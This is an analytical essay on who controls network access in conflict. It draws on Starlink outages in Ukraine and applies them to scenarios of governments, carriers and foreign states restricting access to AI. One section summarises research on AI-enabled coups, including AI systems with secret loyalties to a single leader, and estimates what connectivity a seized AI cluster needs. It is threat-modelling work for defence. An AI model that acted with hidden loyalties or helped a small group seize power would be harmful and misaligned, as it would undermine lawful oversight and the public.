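Elon Musk's control of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best-documented case of a private owner deciding who stays connected in a war. In February 2022, Musk announced that Starlink was active in Ukraine, ten hours after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked for terminals. Soldiers used it to send drone video and aim artillery, and officials used it to reach state data that Ukraine had moved to the cloud, much as they might reach an AI model hosted abroad.

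Reuters (2025) reports that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Three people familiar with the order said staff complied, deactivating at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official blamed the blackout for a failed attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, though Ukraine later retook the town.

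SpaceX calls the report inaccurate but hasn't said which parts are wrong, and Musk wrote in March 2025 that the company would never do such a thing. The three sources believe Musk feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. Reuters couldn't establish the motive, the exact date or the length of the outage. One Ukrainian specialist remembers it lasting several hours, and another remembers several days.

A better-known story about Crimea has weaker support. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to provide coverage can have the same effect on a battlefield as cutting it off, but it doesn't take away a service that people already rely on.

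Poland says it bought about 25,000 Starlink terminals, roughly half of those in Ukraine, and pays to keep them connected, but SpaceX could still decide where they worked. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks.

The control can also be precise enough to cut off one army's terminals while the other's keep working on the same battlefield. Ukraine's defense ministry has put its Starlink terminals on an approved list that it updates once a day, while terminals in Russian hands are blocked, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Внесені в «білий список» Starlink працюють, а термінали росіян*.

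On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian officials and soldiers reported trouble with Starshield, the military version of Starlink. In Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), an adviser to Ukraine's president and a former defense adviser said the restrictions slowed drones at the front. A day later, according to Meduza's *Starlink service for Ukraine’s military fully resumes* (2026), a defense ministry source said Starshield was working "on the move" again. That phrase suggests the limits applied to moving terminals.

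Responsibility for the October restrictions is less clear than their effect. They came during a crisis between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, and a Kyiv adviser linked them to the "political situation" (Katola, *New Starlink restrictions disrupt Ukrainian drone missions*, 2026). Washington didn't officially confirm any restriction. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the order came from the White House, and one senior official said that it did not come from the president (Meduza, *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House*, 2026). If the sources are right, Musk's company followed a government's order in 2026, whereas in 2022 it apparently acted on its owner's judgment, though Ukrainian troops who lost service would have had trouble telling the two cases apart.

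### Three contests over access to AI

The table applies these limits to three situations. Only parts of them have happened, and no documented case involves a leader who has seized an AI cluster.

| | A government denies AI to rivals or the public | Carriers or engineers obstruct a leader who has seized AI facilities | A foreign state presses a dependent country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours at a single gateway | Minutes for one line, far longer for every route | Almost at once through a provider or satellite company |
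| **Reversibility** | Easy, though users and businesses may leave | Easy, including by force | Easy, but lost trust returns slowly |
| **Collateral damage** | Very large for a shutdown, smaller for selective blocking | Small if they cut only the cluster's lines | Small if it targets accounts, large if it targets cables |
| **Visibility** | High for a shutdown, low for throttling | High for a cut, low for slow repairs | The effect is visible, but the source of the order may not be |
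| **People needed** | Few at one gateway, many with independent operators | Staff at every remaining carrier | Perhaps a few officials and engineers |

**A government that denies AI to others** needs a way to keep its own access. It can run models on chips inside the country or keep a few approved connections to a foreign provider open. But a foreign provider can refuse service, as Iranians found when they lost ChatGPT in October 2026.

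If a government shut down network access, its opponents would immediately lose hosted models and have only the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The government could stop them from using those only by finding and seizing the computers. But a desktop machine can probably serve only a small group, so a blockade could still leave the government with far more AI than its opponents. A full shutdown would also harm the economy, including companies that support the government, which gives the government a reason to prefer an approved list or blocks on particular services.

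**A leader who has seized AI facilities** is the hardest case for network control. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson discusses a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to take power. The paper's main concern is that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. Its three central risks are AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. Control of communications networks isn't one of them, but network staff are among the people whose cooperation matters, since someone still has to splice broken fiber by hand.

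Suppose the leader wants 10,000 agents to work for ministries and military units around the country. At the rate measured for a personal assistant, the agents would send about 1.2 Gb/s to the models and receive 2.5 Gb/s. A single 10 Gb/s connection could carry this traffic, so carriers that opposed the leader would have to close nearly every route, including satellites, to cut the agents off. Carriers could do more harm to a training run spread over many sites, because two well-chosen cuts can divide it. If the owner's software stops without regular permission from outside, a lasting cut would also stop the chips. Otherwise the models keep working for whoever is in the building, and only a loss of power or cooling, or someone inside, can shut them down.

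Past cases give little reason to expect network engineers to refuse orders. The order to cut Starlink coverage over Kherson shocked some employees, according to Reuters, but staff carried it out. Access providers in Egypt and mobile operators in Uganda also complied with their governments' shutdowns. T-Mobile employees did cut a cable to expel hackers, but they were protecting their own company. Engineers who resisted soldiers would take a much greater risk.

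For carrier staff resisting a power grab, slow repairs and lost paperwork are safer than open refusal because both look like ordinary bad service. The delays might give courts or loyal troops days to act. But a leader with armed supporters can eventually replace the control room staff, and a president could claim wartime powers over the lines. Encouraging carriers to judge who rules lawfully is also dangerous, because they can use the same means to isolate a usurper or an elected government. If a carrier cuts the public network by mistake, it also silences the people organizing resistance.

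**A foreign state that presses a dependent country** has a more practical tool, which is to restrict service to chosen users. The Starshield episode may be an example. The restrictions began without warning, affected a particular group of users and ended in about a day. For AI, the pressing state would probably order the AI company to act, since the company can suspend one ministry's accounts without cutting off the country's hospitals. Russia's experience in 2022 suggests that ordering one transit carrier to disconnect would achieve much less.

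Customers can't always switch providers quickly. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, about 12 times as many as OneWeb, its most advanced rival, and an analyst at the consultancy Novaspace said that no existing system could replace it. But each time a provider uses its control over the network, it gives customers a reason to look for alternatives. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) discussed alternatives for Ukrainian drones two days after the October restrictions. Taiwan is developing its own satellites, and Poland pays for several systems so that it still has service if one fails. Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, expected no quick end to the dispute even though service had returned two weeks earlier.

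This supports Drezner's doubts about the long run and Farrell and Newman's theory about the short run. A threat may be worth more to a state than carrying it out, provided the target believes it. Ukraine had reason to believe such a threat, because it needed Washington's consent even to extend where it used Starlink, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. A country that hosts the other side's data centers is better placed, because it can respond to a threat against its accounts by threatening the chips in those data centers.

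### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Most network faults have ordinary causes. The International Cable Protection Committee counts less than 1% of undersea cable breaks as deliberate. If an investigator starts from 1% and finds a sign that is ten times as common in deliberate breaks as in accidents, the probability that the break was deliberate rises to only about 9%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 50%.

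| Sign | What it could mean | Innocent explanation | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's IPv6 routes disappear while IPv4 still works | A shutdown is beginning | A router fault or maintenance | Whether several operators withdraw routes together |
| Selected officials or companies get unfiltered connections | The government is preparing to cut off everyone else | Priority for emergency services | Who qualifies, and whether the rules are public |
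| A government moves all international traffic to one carrier | It wants a single point of control | Lower costs or a merger | Whether independent operators may keep their own routes |
| One AI service fails and its rivals work | A block or political pressure | A software fault, or the provider's own rules | Tests of each connection step from several networks |
| A carrier keeps postponing repairs or upgrades for one customer | Deliberate obstruction | Permits, missing parts or an unpaid bill | Whether other customers on the route wait as long |
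| A seized or nationalized AI campus adds private lines to military offices | Its new rulers expect carriers to refuse service | An ordinary backup or defense contract | Whether the work has a budget and outside oversight |

The sign in the top row appeared almost five hours before Iran's shutdown in January 2026. In that time, an AI company watching the routes could have warned its customers, and people in Iran could have downloaded a model.

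Soldiers can lose network service because of a deliberate decision or a technical fault. In July 2025 a Ukrainian commander wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. The outage lasted about two and a half hours and must have looked like a repeat of the one at Kherson. SpaceX attributed it to a software problem, and because it was worldwide, a decision aimed at Ukraine was unlikely.
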